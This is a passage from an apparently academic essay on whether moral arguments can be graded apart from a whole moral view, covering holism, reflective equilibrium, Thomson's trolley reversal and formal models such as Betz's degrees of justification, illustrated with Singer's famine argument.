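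In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all of a person's beliefs, including logic and mathematics, and philosophers now call this general idea the Duhem–Quine thesis. Quine doubted that ethics had anything comparable to observation, but his friend Morton White disagreed. In *What Is and What Ought to Be Done* (1981), White argued that moral and factual beliefs are tested together against experience, which includes feelings of obligation as well as what people see and hear.

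White's example was an argument that a woman who had an abortion did wrong. It combines the principle that nobody ought to take the life of a human being with the claim that a living foetus is a human being. Someone who feels strongly that the woman did nothing wrong could revise the principle or, White thought, deny the claim about the foetus, even though that claim looks like a description and not a moral judgment. *A Theory of Justice* cites both Quine and White, and *Non-Foundationalism, Holism and Considered Moral Judgements* (1996) draws on those references to argue that Rawls's method is holistic. It also argues that moral judgments may legitimately influence the choice between scientific theories, because evidence alone does not settle that choice.

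Factual and moral beliefs can influence each other. Brun, Betz and Beisbart, the editors of the *Synthese* collection, describe two examples from the philosopher Manuel Cordes. Once DNA testing could produce new evidence, people in Britain came to think it wrong never to reopen a case, and the law gave up its principle against doing so. Cordes also argues that if the empirical evidence doesn't favour either side, someone might reasonably reject determinism because her moral beliefs fit together better without it.

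That condition matters because White's theory might seem to let a reader who dislikes Singer's conclusion escape it by persuading herself that relief never reaches anyone. Her dislike is a poor reason to ignore the evidence about what relief agencies achieve.

Astronomers also had a check that moral philosophers lack, because once they blamed an unseen planet, they could point a telescope at where it should be. A reader who blames Singer's principle can look for more cases like Lisa's, but her judgments about them may share any error in her judgment about line 5.

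### Three claims about local support

"You can't judge an argument apart from the whole view" can mean at least three things about local support, the support that an argument's own premises give its conclusion:

- Local support doesn't exist.
- It exists, but nobody can know how strong it is without examining the whole view.
- People can know how strong it is, but only provisionally.

The Duhem–Quine thesis doesn't rule out local support. Astronomers knew that something had to change only because Newton's law and their other assumptions together implied a path that Uranus didn't follow. Without such implications, a failed prediction wouldn't give any reason to revise an assumption.

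The thesis does show that evidence often supports or undermines a hypothesis only given other assumptions. The pond case supports Singer's principle if we assume that it makes no difference whether a rescue happens once or every day. Without this assumption, the support is much weaker. So the question of how strongly a defeasible argument's premises support its conclusion may have no answer until someone specifies the background assumptions. On Makinson and Gärdenfors's definition, it has none until then. But some logicians define defeasible support by what is true in the most normal situations. If they are right, the question has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

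Elgin holds that a single claim gets its justification from the system it belongs to. This view concerns whether anyone should believe an argument's conclusion, and has no bearing on whether the premises support that conclusion. Someone could accept the view and still say that the premises, if true, would be excellent reasons for the conclusion.

Daniels is more helpful to a holist who thinks that local support exists but can't be known without the whole view. His background theories have no clear limit, and beliefs can be relevant in unexpected ways. The member of the ethics committee had no reason to expect that her argument for an age limit on transplants would depend on a theory of personal identity. This shows that she could be wrong about how good her argument was. To show that she couldn't know how good it was, a holist would have to argue that unexamined beliefs overturn careful verdicts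 often, or at least unpredictably enough to make such verdicts worthless. Daniels's argument doesn't go that far. Schmidt's rule that a belief is relevant only if including it would foreseeably change the result also suggests that most of a person's beliefs can be left out.

Daniels does establish that such verdicts are provisional. Rawls's willingness to reopen even fixed points leads to the same conclusion. Most informal logicians would accept this modest conclusion, since Govier already held that whether a case is good depends on the objections known at the time. Valid arguments are partly an exception, since a grader can be wrong about one only by making a mistake in checking it.

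### Sufficiency relative to a background

Someone who accepts all this can still grade arguments if she states which other beliefs she is assuming. An argument has background-relative sufficiency if its premises give enough support for its conclusion, given those beliefs. Blair's test for sufficient support is easy to adapt to this definition. The support is sufficient if, given both the premises and the background beliefs, it would be unreasonable to reject the conclusion or to insist on more evidence first.

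We can add to the short famine argument that the fund is reliable and that you could give without missing the money. For a utilitarian, who thinks we ought to do whatever produces the most wellbeing, this is probably enough to show that you ought to give something. It is also enough for most people who accept Miller's principle. It isn't enough for a libertarian who thinks we have duties not to harm strangers but none to help them. If the conclusion is instead that you ought to give away everything you would otherwise spend on luxuries, both the libertarian and Miller's followers will reject it.

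A grader can then ask whether an argument still supports its conclusion under many different reasonable background views. The argument for giving something does better on this test than the argument for giving up every luxury, and the grader can report this without deciding who is right about duties to strangers.

Philosophers already try to write arguments that pass such a test. Timmerman deliberately doesn't say how many children Lisa has to rescue, so his argument is compatible with every view from libertarianism to one that allows her a single night at the theatre. He concedes that it won't persuade a strictly impartial consequentialist. Luczak describes Singer's arguments as appeals to common sense, meant to work whatever moral theory a reader holds. He compares this aim with the demand by Rawls and others that political justifications rest on considerations accessible to people with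 diverse moral views.

Valid arguments need a different form of the test. If a libertarian adds Singer's four premises to her beliefs and keeps them, she has to accept line 5 and give up her view that nobody has a duty to help. The utilitarian also has to accept line 5, but she gives up nothing. Since the conclusion follows for both, a more informative test is how many reasonable people could accept the premises without giving up something they believe more firmly. Nearly everyone accepts the premises of the short version of Singer's argument, but how strongly those premises support the conclusion depends on a person's other beliefs. The numbered version removes that dependence but includes a premise that many people reject.

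Holists object, with good reason, that someone has to choose the backgrounds, and that this choice is itself a moral judgment. A grader who leaves out the libertarian will find that the short argument holds up against every background. If she includes people who think that foreigners' lives matter less, it will hold up against fewer. She will probably want to exclude them as unreasonable, but her reason is likely to be that everyone's life matters equally, which is close to what Singer needs for his argument. She can also change the result by, for instance, listing six varieties of utilitarianism and only one of libertarianism.

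I would not expect any neutral rule to remove this difficulty, but it affects some verdicts more than others.

A grader can say that "these premises are enough for someone who accepts Miller's principle, and not for a strict libertarian" without deciding which of the two is reasonable. That question matters once she sums up her results and calls the argument strong or weak. Even then she needs less agreement than she would to settle the moral question, because two graders can disagree about utilitarianism and both think it a reasonable view. An argument can also hold up under many background views and still have a false conclusion. For example, most respectable moral outlooks once agreed that wives should obey their husbands.

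### Thomson changes her mind

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson reversed her own well-known verdict because of one new argument. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. Most people think he may throw the switch. Most also think that a bystander on a footbridge mustn't save the five by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one forbids both acts, so it conflicts with the first judgment. In 1985 Thomson kept both judgments and rejected the principle, but in "Turning the Trolley" (2008) she accepted the principle and gave up the judgment about the switch.

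Thomson's new argument adds a third track, on which the trolley would kill the bystander himself. He has no duty to give up his life for the five. But if he won't, Thomson says, he mustn't sacrifice the workman's life instead, just as someone who wants Oxfam to have more money mustn't steal it when she could give her own.

She then takes the third track away and considers two kinds of bystander. One who would have been unwilling to die for the five can't "decently regard himself as entitled" to make someone else die for them. One who would have been willing should still take the permissible course and let the trolley run on, because the workman has no duty to die either and hasn't agreed to. If neither kind of bystander may throw the switch, it seems that no bystander may.

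Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs this as eight steps of adjustment between principles and commitments, which are the views on the topic that Thomson accepts at each stage. Thomson starts with five commitments and two principles, and they conflict. She could have restored consistency at once by reversing her verdict on the switch. But Rechnitzer's version of reflective equilibrium, taken from Baumberger and Brun, requires a plausible argument for every change to a commitment that someone brought to the process, and consistency alone isn't one. The verdict also seemed credible in its own right, and the bystander at the switch might have been more like the trolley's driver, who Thomson thought must steer towards the one, than like the man on the footbridge.

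The cases with the third track, the theft for Oxfam and the two kinds of bystander changed Thomson's position. By the last stage she had nine principles and many more commitments, and nearly all of them fitted together, with her old verdict as the exception. Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson could now defend giving up that verdict. Rechnitzer adds that a person might accept Thomson's argument and still have the intuition that throwing the switch is fine, because intuitions are reasons for commitments and don't have to change with them.

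Yet Rechnitzer denies that Thomson reached reflective equilibrium. Thomson hadn't supported her position with background theories, defended the distinction between killing and letting die that it relies on, or developed a rival position to compare it with. On this account, Thomson had good reason to abandon her old verdict, but her new one isn't yet justified.

Rechnitzer worked out how Thomson's new argument affected a stated set of beliefs, which was larger than the argument but much smaller than a whole moral view. The set included nothing about promises or taxation, for instance. This is evidence that one can know what an argument supports without examining the whole view.

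Thomson's result depends on her stipulation that the intuitions about the various cases were about equally strong, so that many together could outweigh one. Someone who felt much surer about the switch than about the rest might reasonably keep the old verdict. She also risks double counting, because the willing and unwilling bystanders are the original bystander with one detail filled in. She had no immediate view about the willing one and reached her verdict on him only by argument, so that verdict adds little weight of its own.

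In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) attacks the steps of the argument directly. Suppose you could save five people by letting your own toenail be blackened, but you wouldn't do it. You then can't decently regard yourself as entitled to blacken a stranger's toenail, but if that were the only way to save the five, you ought to do it. So the fact that a bystander can't decently regard himself as entitled to throw the switch doesn't show that he mustn't. Shaver also points out that the third track is unnecessary to the argument about the willing bystander, since Thomson could have said from the start that the workman hadn't consented. Most people knew that all along and still thought five deaths were worse.

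Shaver also considers repairing the argument with the principle that you may impose a cost on someone only if you would have had a duty to bear it yourself. He replies that we are more confident that the bystander may throw the switch than that this principle is true. In *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, Graham also thinks that Thomson's new view is mistaken.

A grader could raise the toenail objection after reading a page of Thomson, and utilitarians and most of their opponents would take it seriously. The appeal to greater confidence in the old verdict works only for readers who have that confidence, and Thomson had lost it by 2008.

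## Measuring what one argument adds to a whole position

Rechnitzer traced how Thomson's new argument affected a stated list of beliefs, but didn't quantify the effect. Other philosophers have built models that can quantify such effects by representing a person's view as a set of sentences with logical or probabilistic links between them. For a short argument, the calculations are easy enough to do by hand.

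### Dialectical structures and the degree of justification

The philosopher Gregor Betz represents a debate as a dialectical structure, a pool of sentences linked by deductively valid arguments. An argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion contradicts one of those premises.

A complete position assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in the pool. According to Betz's *Revamping Hypothetico-Deductivism* (2011), a complete position is coherent if it gives equivalent sentences the same value, gives contradictory sentences opposite values, and never makes all the premises of an argument true and the conclusion false. Most people have opinions on only some of the sentences. Their partial position is coherent if they could extend it to a coherent complete position.

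In *On degrees of justification*, Betz (2009) defines a claim's degree of justification as the share of coherent positions in which the claim is true. The conditional version, for someone who already accepts certain sentences, is the same share calculated only over the coherent positions that contain those sentences.

To apply this to Singer, it helps to compress his numbered argument into two premises and a conclusion:

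- **P**: Anyone who can prevent something very bad, without sacrificing anything morally significant, ought to do so.
- **L**: Affluent people's means of preventing something very bad is to give away what they spend on luxuries, and this would cost them nothing morally significant.
- **G**: Affluent people ought to give that money away.

Three sentences allow eight complete positions. The argument rules out only one of them:

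| P | L | G | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | no |
| true | false | true | yes |
| true | false | false | yes |
| false | true | true | yes |
| false | true | false | yes |
| false | false | true | yes |
| false | false | false | yes |

Before anyone gives the argument, G is true in four of the eight positions. Afterwards it is true in four of seven, so its degree of justification rises from 1/2 to 4/7. *Degrees of justification*, from the documentation for taupy, a program that counts positions, gives a matching result in its worked example, where the conclusion of a two-premise argument is false in 3/7 of the positions and so true in 4/7.

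The change is larger for readers who already hold some of these views:

| What the reader already accepts | Claim | Before the argument | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | G | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| P | G | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P and L | G | 1/2 | 1 |
| not-G | L | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| P and not-G | L | 1/2 | 0 |

The same argument supports its conclusion for some readers and counts against a premise for others. Singer's argument gives someone who accepts his principle a reason to think she ought to give. But if a reader is sure that she needn't give, the argument gives her a reason to doubt that her luxuries are insignificant, and if she also accepts the principle, she has to deny that they are.

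A grader who assesses local sufficiency looks only at the third row, where the reader accepts both premises, and that row is the same for every valid argument. A holist is interested in the other rows, which vary with what the reader believes. Both can use the same table without contradicting each other.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) uses Betz's framework to model two debaters who take turns introducing arguments, each of which shrinks the set of tenable positions. The debaters prefer to change their positions as little as possible. For a reader who held P, L and not-G, this preference doesn't determine which of the three to revise, because changing her mind about any one of them would restore coherence, and each change is equally small.

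### Further arguments and objections

Betz lists some ways a new argument changes a claim's degree of justification. An independent argument, meaning one whose premises are new to the debate, raises the degree of justification if it supports the claim and lowers it if it attacks an argument for the claim. The size of these effects is easy to work out for the famine case.

Suppose someone adds a second argument for G, with two new premises: rich countries helped to cause the famine, and people in countries that help to cause a famine ought to give what they spend on luxuries to its victims. There are now five sentences and 32 assignments. G is true in 16 of them, all of which the arguments allow. Where G is false, the two premises of each argument cannot both be true, which leaves three combinations for each pair and so nine positions. G is true in 16 of the 25 remaining positions, so its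 degree of justification is 64 per cent, up from 57 per cent with Singer's argument alone.

Suppose instead that the new argument attacks L. Its premises are that luxuries give people's lives much of their meaning, and that whatever does so is morally significant. G is true in 14 of the 25 positions that remain (56 per cent). The objection has barely lowered the figure, because the count includes positions that reject its premises. For a reader who accepts both premises, L is false and the figure for G returns to 50 per cent. Singer's argument is still valid, but it gives her no support for G.

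### What the count measures

Betz's case for using these counts to guide belief doesn't assume that the positions are equally likely. Degrees of justification obey the axioms of probability under certain conditions, but he denies that they explain what people ordinarily mean by "probable". He treats them as a sign of robustness. A person can combine a claim that has a high degree of justification with many different views on the other sentences, so she is less likely to have to abandon it when she changes her mind about something else. Betz thinks it is rational to want robust beliefs, and reports simulations suggesting that a high degree of justification may also be a sign of closeness to the truth.

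Robustness is worth having, but it depends heavily on how someone writes out the argument. If a single premise combines P and L, there are four assignments, and the argument raises the robustness of G to 2/3. With the four premises of Singer's numbered list, there are 32 assignments, and the argument raises the conclusion's robustness only to 16/31, or just under 52 per cent. The argument is no weaker in the longer form, but it has more premises that an imaginary debater could deny, including that starvation is bad.

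The conditional version removes most of this distortion. If nobody in a discussion doubts that starvation is bad, we can count only the positions that include this claim, and do the same for any other premise that everybody accepts. A grader would have to say which premises she assumed, because the figure depends on them.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Betz's degrees of justification show which options an argument leaves open, but not how someone should choose among them. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) adds a rule for choosing. Its model begins with a pool of sentences and valid arguments, as before. A person's commitments are sentences from this pool. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways. The person also has a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as its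 principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from these principles, including the principles themselves.

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory for three things:

- **Account**: how well the theory's content matches the current commitments.
- **Systematicity**: how few principles the theory needs for the content it has.
- **Faithfulness**: how far the current commitments preserve those the person started with.

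To calculate account, we compare the person's commitments with the theory's content on each sentence in the pool. The penalty is 1 if they contradict each other or if the person has a commitment that the theory doesn't imply, 0.3 if the theory implies something she isn't committed to, and 0 otherwise. We add up the penalties, divide by the number of sentences (counting a sentence and its negation as one), square the result and subtract it from 1.

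Faithfulness is scored in the same way, with a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that the person now denies or has dropped, and no penalty for new commitments. To score systematicity, we subtract 1 from the number of principles, divide by the number of sentences in the theory's content, square the result and subtract that square from 1. A theory with no principles scores 0.

The overall score is a weighted sum. In their illustrations, Beisbart and colleagues use

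score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The person then alternates between two steps, picking the theory that scores best with her current commitments and then the commitments that score best with that theory. When options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. She stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

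She may stop at a combination that isn't an equilibrium. An equilibrium must have the highest score of all possible combinations, not just those she can reach in one step, and its theory must be consistent with its commitments. In a full equilibrium, the theory also implies every commitment and nothing else.

### Singer's argument in the model

Suppose a reader starts with P, L and not-G. She finds both of Singer's premises plausible and his conclusion incredible.

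She first looks for a theory. If she takes P and L as her principles, they also imply G, which contradicts one of her three commitments. Account is 1 − (1/3)² = 0.889. The theory has two principles and three sentences in its content, so systematicity is also 1 − (1/3)² = 0.889. Faithfulness is 1, because she hasn't changed her commitments yet. The score is 0.311 + 0.489 + 0.100 = 0.900. If she uses P as her only principle, systematicity rises to 1, but the theory doesn't account for two of her commitments, and the score falls to 0.844.

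Two other theories also score 0.900. One has the principles P and not-G, which imply that L is false, and the other has L and not-G, which imply that P is false. Any two of her commitments rule out the third, so the model gives her no reason to prefer one solution to another, and she has to choose at random.

Say she happens to choose P and L. She now reconsiders her commitments:

- If she keeps not-G, the score stays at 0.900.
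- If she drops not-G and takes no view on G, it is 0.924.
- If she accepts G, it is 0.928.

So she accepts Singer's conclusion. She loses a little faithfulness, but her theory now accounts for her commitments perfectly. Another round changes nothing, so she stops.

Yet she isn't in equilibrium. She would score higher in the model, at 0.956, if P were her only principle and her only commitment, which would leave her with no opinion about luxuries or about giving. She can't get there in one step, because dropping L from only her theory or only her commitments would lower her score.

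This odd advice arises because a theory with one principle gets the maximum score for systematicity even if it implies nothing beyond itself, and systematicity has more than half the weight. The same formula works much better in the example the model's designers use, where one principle implies most of what a person starts out believing. In 500 runs of that example from random starting points, 95 per cent of the stopping points had the highest possible score, and three quarters of those were full equilibria.

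We can also use the model to measure what the drowning child adds. We add a fourth sentence to the pool, that the passer-by ought to save the child, and assume that P implies it and that the reader is committed to it from the start. The theory with the principles P and L and the theory with P and not-G now both score 0.944 at the first step. The theory with L and not-G, which rejects Singer's principle, scores only 0.851 because it doesn't account for her judgment about the child. This example breaks the tie in favour of the principle, but it doesn't help her decide whether to accept the conclusion or deny that her luxuries are insignificant.

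This is close to what Rawls and Daniels had in mind when they said that principles gain support from judgments about cases. But the model only counts judgments, so the judgment about the child's rescue matters as much as any other commitment. Beisbart and colleagues say that they left out weights for how firmly someone holds each commitment in order to keep the model simple, and that these weights would be easy to add.

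### The choice of weights

The three-sentence example can test how much the weights matter. For a reader who begins with P, L and not-G, the table below gives one of the best-scoring combinations under each of four sets of weights. Others tie with it in every row because her three commitments play the same role.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Principles | Commitments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
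| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | P | P | full equilibrium |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | P, L | P, L, G | full equilibrium |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | P | P, L | equilibrium, but not full |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | P, L | P, L, not-G | no equilibrium |

With the weights in the second row, the reader who accepted Singer's conclusion would have reached a full equilibrium. In the third row, she keeps L although her theory doesn't account for it. In the last row, faithfulness has so much weight that she does best by keeping all her original commitments, though they are inconsistent. Her argument, her starting point and the rules are the same in every row.

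Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. They point out that critics who call reflective equilibrium too conservative are making a claim about how much weight faithfulness gets. When they varied the weights at random in their own example, 88 per cent of the stopping places still had the highest possible score. This shows that the two steps usually find the best combination for given weights, but not that the best combination stays the same when the weights change.

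The weights are a serious obstacle for a grader. She could work out how a student's argument changes the score of a stated position, but two graders with different weights could disagree about whether the argument gives the student reason to accept the conclusion. They would still agree that the argument rules out holding P, L and not-G together, because that doesn't depend on the weights.

### Dellsén's probabilistic account

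Finnur Dellsén, a philosopher at the University of Iceland, uses probabilities instead of weights. *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (Dellsén 2024) treats people's starting judgments as credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. It treats the theories they end up with as claims they accept, meaning they are prepared to use them as premises. Acceptance, unlike credence, doesn't come in degrees.

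Dellsén shows why a rule of accepting whatever is probable enough fails. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and someone has a credence of 0.8 in each of two independent claims. She would accept both claims but not their conjunction, which has a probability of only 0.64. Under this rule, a person might even have to accept every implication of utilitarianism for particular cases while not accepting utilitarianism itself.

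Dellsén compares whole theories instead. A theory is comprehensive if it answers every question a person has about a topic. A person is in reflective equilibrium if her credences obey the rules of probability and she accepts only what follows from the comprehensive theory she finds most probable. The claims she accepts are then consistent with one another, and she is prepared to accept whatever follows from them.

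If her only questions are whether P, L and G are true, the comprehensive theories are the seven coherent positions in the first table. Suppose she gives these credences:

- 30 per cent to the position in which P, L and G are all true
- 25 per cent to the one in which only P is true
- 20 per cent to the one in which only L is true
- 15 per cent to the one in which none is true
- 10 per cent, in total, to the three in which G is true but at least one premise is false.

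The first position is the most probable, so she accepts G. But her credence in G is only 40 per cent, so she accepts a conclusion she thinks is probably false. Dellsén regards this as an advantage of the account, because philosophers do accept implausible implications of theories they think are the best available. A stricter version requires the best theory to be *much* more probable than any that denies the claim. On that version, she probably wouldn't accept G, because 30 per cent isn't much more than 25.

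The account also makes her acceptance of Singer's conclusion depend on how finely she divides the alternatives, which is harder to defend. Suppose she starts to wonder whether affluent people should give to the nearest refugees or to the neediest, and can't decide. Her 30 per cent now divides into two theories with 15 per cent each. The position in which only P is true doesn't divide, since it implies that nobody has to give the money to either group. At 25 per cent, it is now the most probable theory, so she has to stop accepting G and accept its negation, even though her credence in G hasn't changed. The stricter version would give some protection against such reversals, but it wouldn't remove the dependence on how she divides the alternatives.

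Dellsén describes the final state but not how a person should reach it. A single argument still has a clear role in that state. It rules out one combination of answers, so the person has to move any credence they gave that combination to the remaining ones.

### Dorling on credit and blame

In *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods*, Betz also interprets arguments as constraints on people's degrees of belief. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them on new evidence, have applied such constraints to Duhem's problem of deciding which hypothesis to blame when a prediction fails.

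The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed the best-known solution in 1979. His example was the moon, which gradually speeds up as seen from the earth. Laplace had apparently shown that Newton's theory predicted the observed rate. Adams then found a mistake in Laplace's calculations, and the corrected prediction conflicted with the observations. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter.

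Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this was rational. He supposes that an astronomer was initially 90 per cent confident of Newton's theory (T) and 60 per cent confident of the auxiliary hypothesis (H), and that the two were independent. If H was false, the observed result was no surprise. If H was true and T was false, only about one fiftieth of the credence he gave to rival theories went to theories that would explain the result. We can multiply the initial credence in each combination by how well it explains the observation, taking the value for a false H as 1:

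| Combination | Initial credence | Relative chance of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and H | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T and not-H | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| not-T and H | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| not-T and not-H | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012, and those for the combinations in which T is true add up to 0.36. Dividing 0.36 by 0.4012 gives 0.897, so the astronomer's confidence in Newton's theory falls only from 90 to 89.7 per cent. His confidence in the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 60 to 0.3 per cent.

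If we merely counted the three remaining combinations, each hypothesis would be true in one of them, and we would have equal reason to doubt both. Dorling found that Newton's theory does better than H even if the astronomer trusted it less at the start. If we reverse the initial figures, so that T starts at 60 per cent and H at 90, T falls to 56 per cent and H to about 7. H loses more in both cases because the serious rivals to Newton's theory were no better at explaining the moon's motion.

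Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Many rival theories predicted that living standards would rise, so when they did, Marx's theory lost much of its credibility.

Similar reasoning applies to a reader who becomes certain that Singer's conclusion is false. Suppose she was 60 per cent confident of P and 90 per cent confident of L, and treated them as independent. Suppose also that every rival to Singer's principle she takes seriously lets people keep their luxuries. Her confidence in P then falls to 13 per cent, but her confidence in L falls only to 78 per cent. Singer's principle is in the same position as Marx, because its rivals easily explain why she needn't give.

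But if Berkey is right, some of the rivals are demanding too. Suppose four fifths of the reader's credence in rival principles goes to ones that would also require her to give the money if L were true, and that no rival would require it if L were false. Then P falls only to 35 per cent, while L falls from 90 to 42. She has to doubt her belief about luxuries much more, because rejecting Singer's principle is now a weaker explanation of why she may keep the money. So how much an argument counts against one of its premises depends partly on principles outside the argument. Rawls would also object to her certainty about G, since he thought even our firmest judgments were open to revision.

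In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo doubts that Dorling solved Duhem's problem. She points out that a scientist who swapped the roles of the two hypotheses would reach the opposite verdict by the same method. In her view, the calculation reconstructs what someone already believes, and Duhem's problem becomes the problem of justifying the numbers. She also thinks that 0.3 per cent is far too low for the auxiliary hypothesis. The moon's behaviour showed that nobody had ruled out an effect from tidal friction, but scientists needed separate evidence that friction was responsible.

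Dorling's reversed figures are a partial reply, because they show that the verdict stays the same under large changes in the initial credences. But the result also depends on the factor of one fiftieth, and the reversed figures don't address the objection to that factor. Astronomers could at least investigate the tides, whereas a reader of Singer has no comparable way to check how much credence each rival moral principle deserves. The calculation is still useful to her, because it shows that she and someone who blames a different premise may disagree about the available rivals rather than about Singer's logic.

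### New sentences and defeasible arguments

All these models need a list of sentences or theories before the calculation can start. In the 2021 model, the pool contains every relevant sentence from the beginning. But Thomson changed her mind because she thought of a third track, which a pool drawn up in 1985 wouldn't have included. A modeller could add it afterwards and recalculate, but couldn't have learned from the earlier score that such a case existed. Bayesians face a similar problem, since nobody has a credence in a proposition they have never considered.

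Large pools of sentences are also hard to search. A person can accept, reject or take no view on each sentence, so three sentences allow 27 sets of commitments and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Beisbart and colleagues concede that their two steps make unrealistic demands and suggest letting people change only one commitment at a time.

Their model represents narrow equilibrium, since it contains only commitments and a theory. They suggest bringing in background theories either by adding them to the pool and holding them fixed, or by counting an argument as valid if its conclusion follows from its premises together with those theories. The second method would let a grader calculate what an argument adds for a utilitarian and for a libertarian, using a different list of valid arguments for each.

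The restriction to deductive links matters more for moral arguments. The short famine argument's premises can be true while its conclusion is false, so it doesn't rule out any position and adds nothing in Betz's framework. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* acknowledges that real arguments are often defeasible but leaves defeasible arguments out for simplicity. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that a later version could include inductive arguments, with some looser kind of coherence in place of consistency.

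A modeller could instead add the premise that nothing defeats the reason to give. The argument would then be valid, and its conclusion would have a degree of justification of 2/3 for a reader who accepts the other premises. But any argument completed this way would get the same result, including the argument that you ought to give a stranger your savings because he has red hair. To distinguish the two arguments, the modeller has to judge how plausible the added premise is in each. She can record that judgment as a probability, but she still has to decide for herself whether starvation is a good enough reason to give.

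## Whether coherence justifies without independent support

The models in the previous section show how an argument affects the beliefs a reader already has, not whether she ought to have had them. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines two packages of judgments, principles and background theories that are each perfectly coherent but contradict each other. A person who accepts one of them can't appeal to coherence to explain why, since the other is just as coherent; she accepts it because she believes what is in it.

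If coherence is all that justifies a belief, a moral argument gets all its force from the set of beliefs it belongs to. But if some judgments deserve a degree of belief on their own, an argument that starts from them has some force before anyone examines the other beliefs in the set.

### Coherent prejudices

The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs cohere doesn't justify them unless some were already credible for a reason other than their coherence. He thought that being convinced of a moral claim doesn't by itself give it that credibility. "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" he asked. In 1985 he wrote that reflective equilibrium seems only to reshuffle a person's initial prejudices.

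Singer had made a similar complaint in 1974. He suggested that our judgments about particular cases probably derive from "discarded religious systems", warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups to survive. He thought it might be best to forget all those judgments and start again from principles as close to self-evident as we can find.

Knight replies that a person's belief in a claim is at least weak evidence for it. We can't rule out that moral truth depends partly on what people believe once they have corrected their errors, so a considered judgment is slightly more likely to be true than a claim nobody believes. But when people disagree, the considered judgments on each side get the same small advantage, so this evidence can't help to decide between them.

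Knight's better reply is that someone seeking a wide equilibrium has to find out what other people think, inside and outside her own society, and try to explain the differences. She should also seek experiences that offset her biases. A white middle-class man might learn from a film about the lives of black working-class women, even if it contains no philosophical argument. People who do all this will probably notice if they hold a view only because of an outdated religious doctrine. Knight admits that some prejudices will survive in a rationalised form, but thinks that every other method has the same problem.

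In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) point out that critics need moral premises of their own. Evolution may have disposed us to think that the survival of our families is good. That discredits the belief only if evolution pushed us in the wrong direction, and we can't tell whether it did without considering whether our families' survival is good. They also doubt that Singer's alternative is safer, because principles that look self-evident can lead to abhorrent conclusions too.

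An argument that a judgment has a disreputable source is a single argument that offers an undercutting defeater. If someone shows that readers feel less obliged to distant strangers only because they can't see them, this feeling gives less support to the claim that distance matters morally. A grader can assess this argument without surveying anyone's moral outlook, but she must assume that visibility is morally irrelevant.

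### A duty to kill at random

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that even a perfect equilibrium isn't enough to justify a belief. Suppose a man calmly and confidently judges that people are morally required to kill someone at random from time to time. He has nothing to gain from it, so his judgment passes Rawls's tests for a considered judgment. If his other beliefs are strange enough, the judgment could survive exposure to every rival theory and argument. Kelly and McGrath think he would still be unreasonable to believe it. They conclude that people should start only from judgments they are already justified in holding, so something other than reflective equilibrium must justify those judgments.

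Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe Yuri Cath's reply that one monstrous judgment among ordinary ones wouldn't last long, because it would conflict with nearly everything else the man believes. To keep it, he would need a whole set of bad judgments, and probably bad background theories as well. Cath thinks such a person would be very wrong but not obviously unreasonable.

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) argue that critics expect too much of justification. It doesn't guarantee truth, and a belief can be justified for one person while others know it to be false. They add that bad starting points may not lead to any equilibrium, in which case the method hasn't justified anything.

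Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede more. They compare Anna, whose belief in random killing has survived the whole process of reflective equilibrium, with Bella, who holds the same belief but has never examined it. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that neither belief is justified, but say that only Anna has inquired responsibly. In drawing this sensible distinction, they accept that good inquiry can end in an unjustified belief.

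In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson (2015) gives examples in which a person's way of revising beliefs is also at fault. In one, Joe notices that his judgments about capital punishment conflict and responds by forming a new belief about the moral value of art. On reflection, he finds this change reasonable. If the method permits any revision that a person endorses on reflection, it must permit Joe's.

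The version that Rechnitzer applied to Thomson would not, because Joe has no plausible argument for the change. This is a good repair, but it creates a problem for a strict holist. Someone now has to judge whether an argument is plausible in order to reach equilibrium, so she can't base that judgment on the equilibrium.

### Whether the method gives any guidance

McPherson's main complaint is that reflective equilibrium can't do the two things people want a method in ethics to do. One is to show whether moral inquiry can succeed at all, given how much people disagree and how easily emotion and self-interest sway them. The other is to settle disputes about how to conduct that inquiry, such as whether to trust judgments about outlandish cases.

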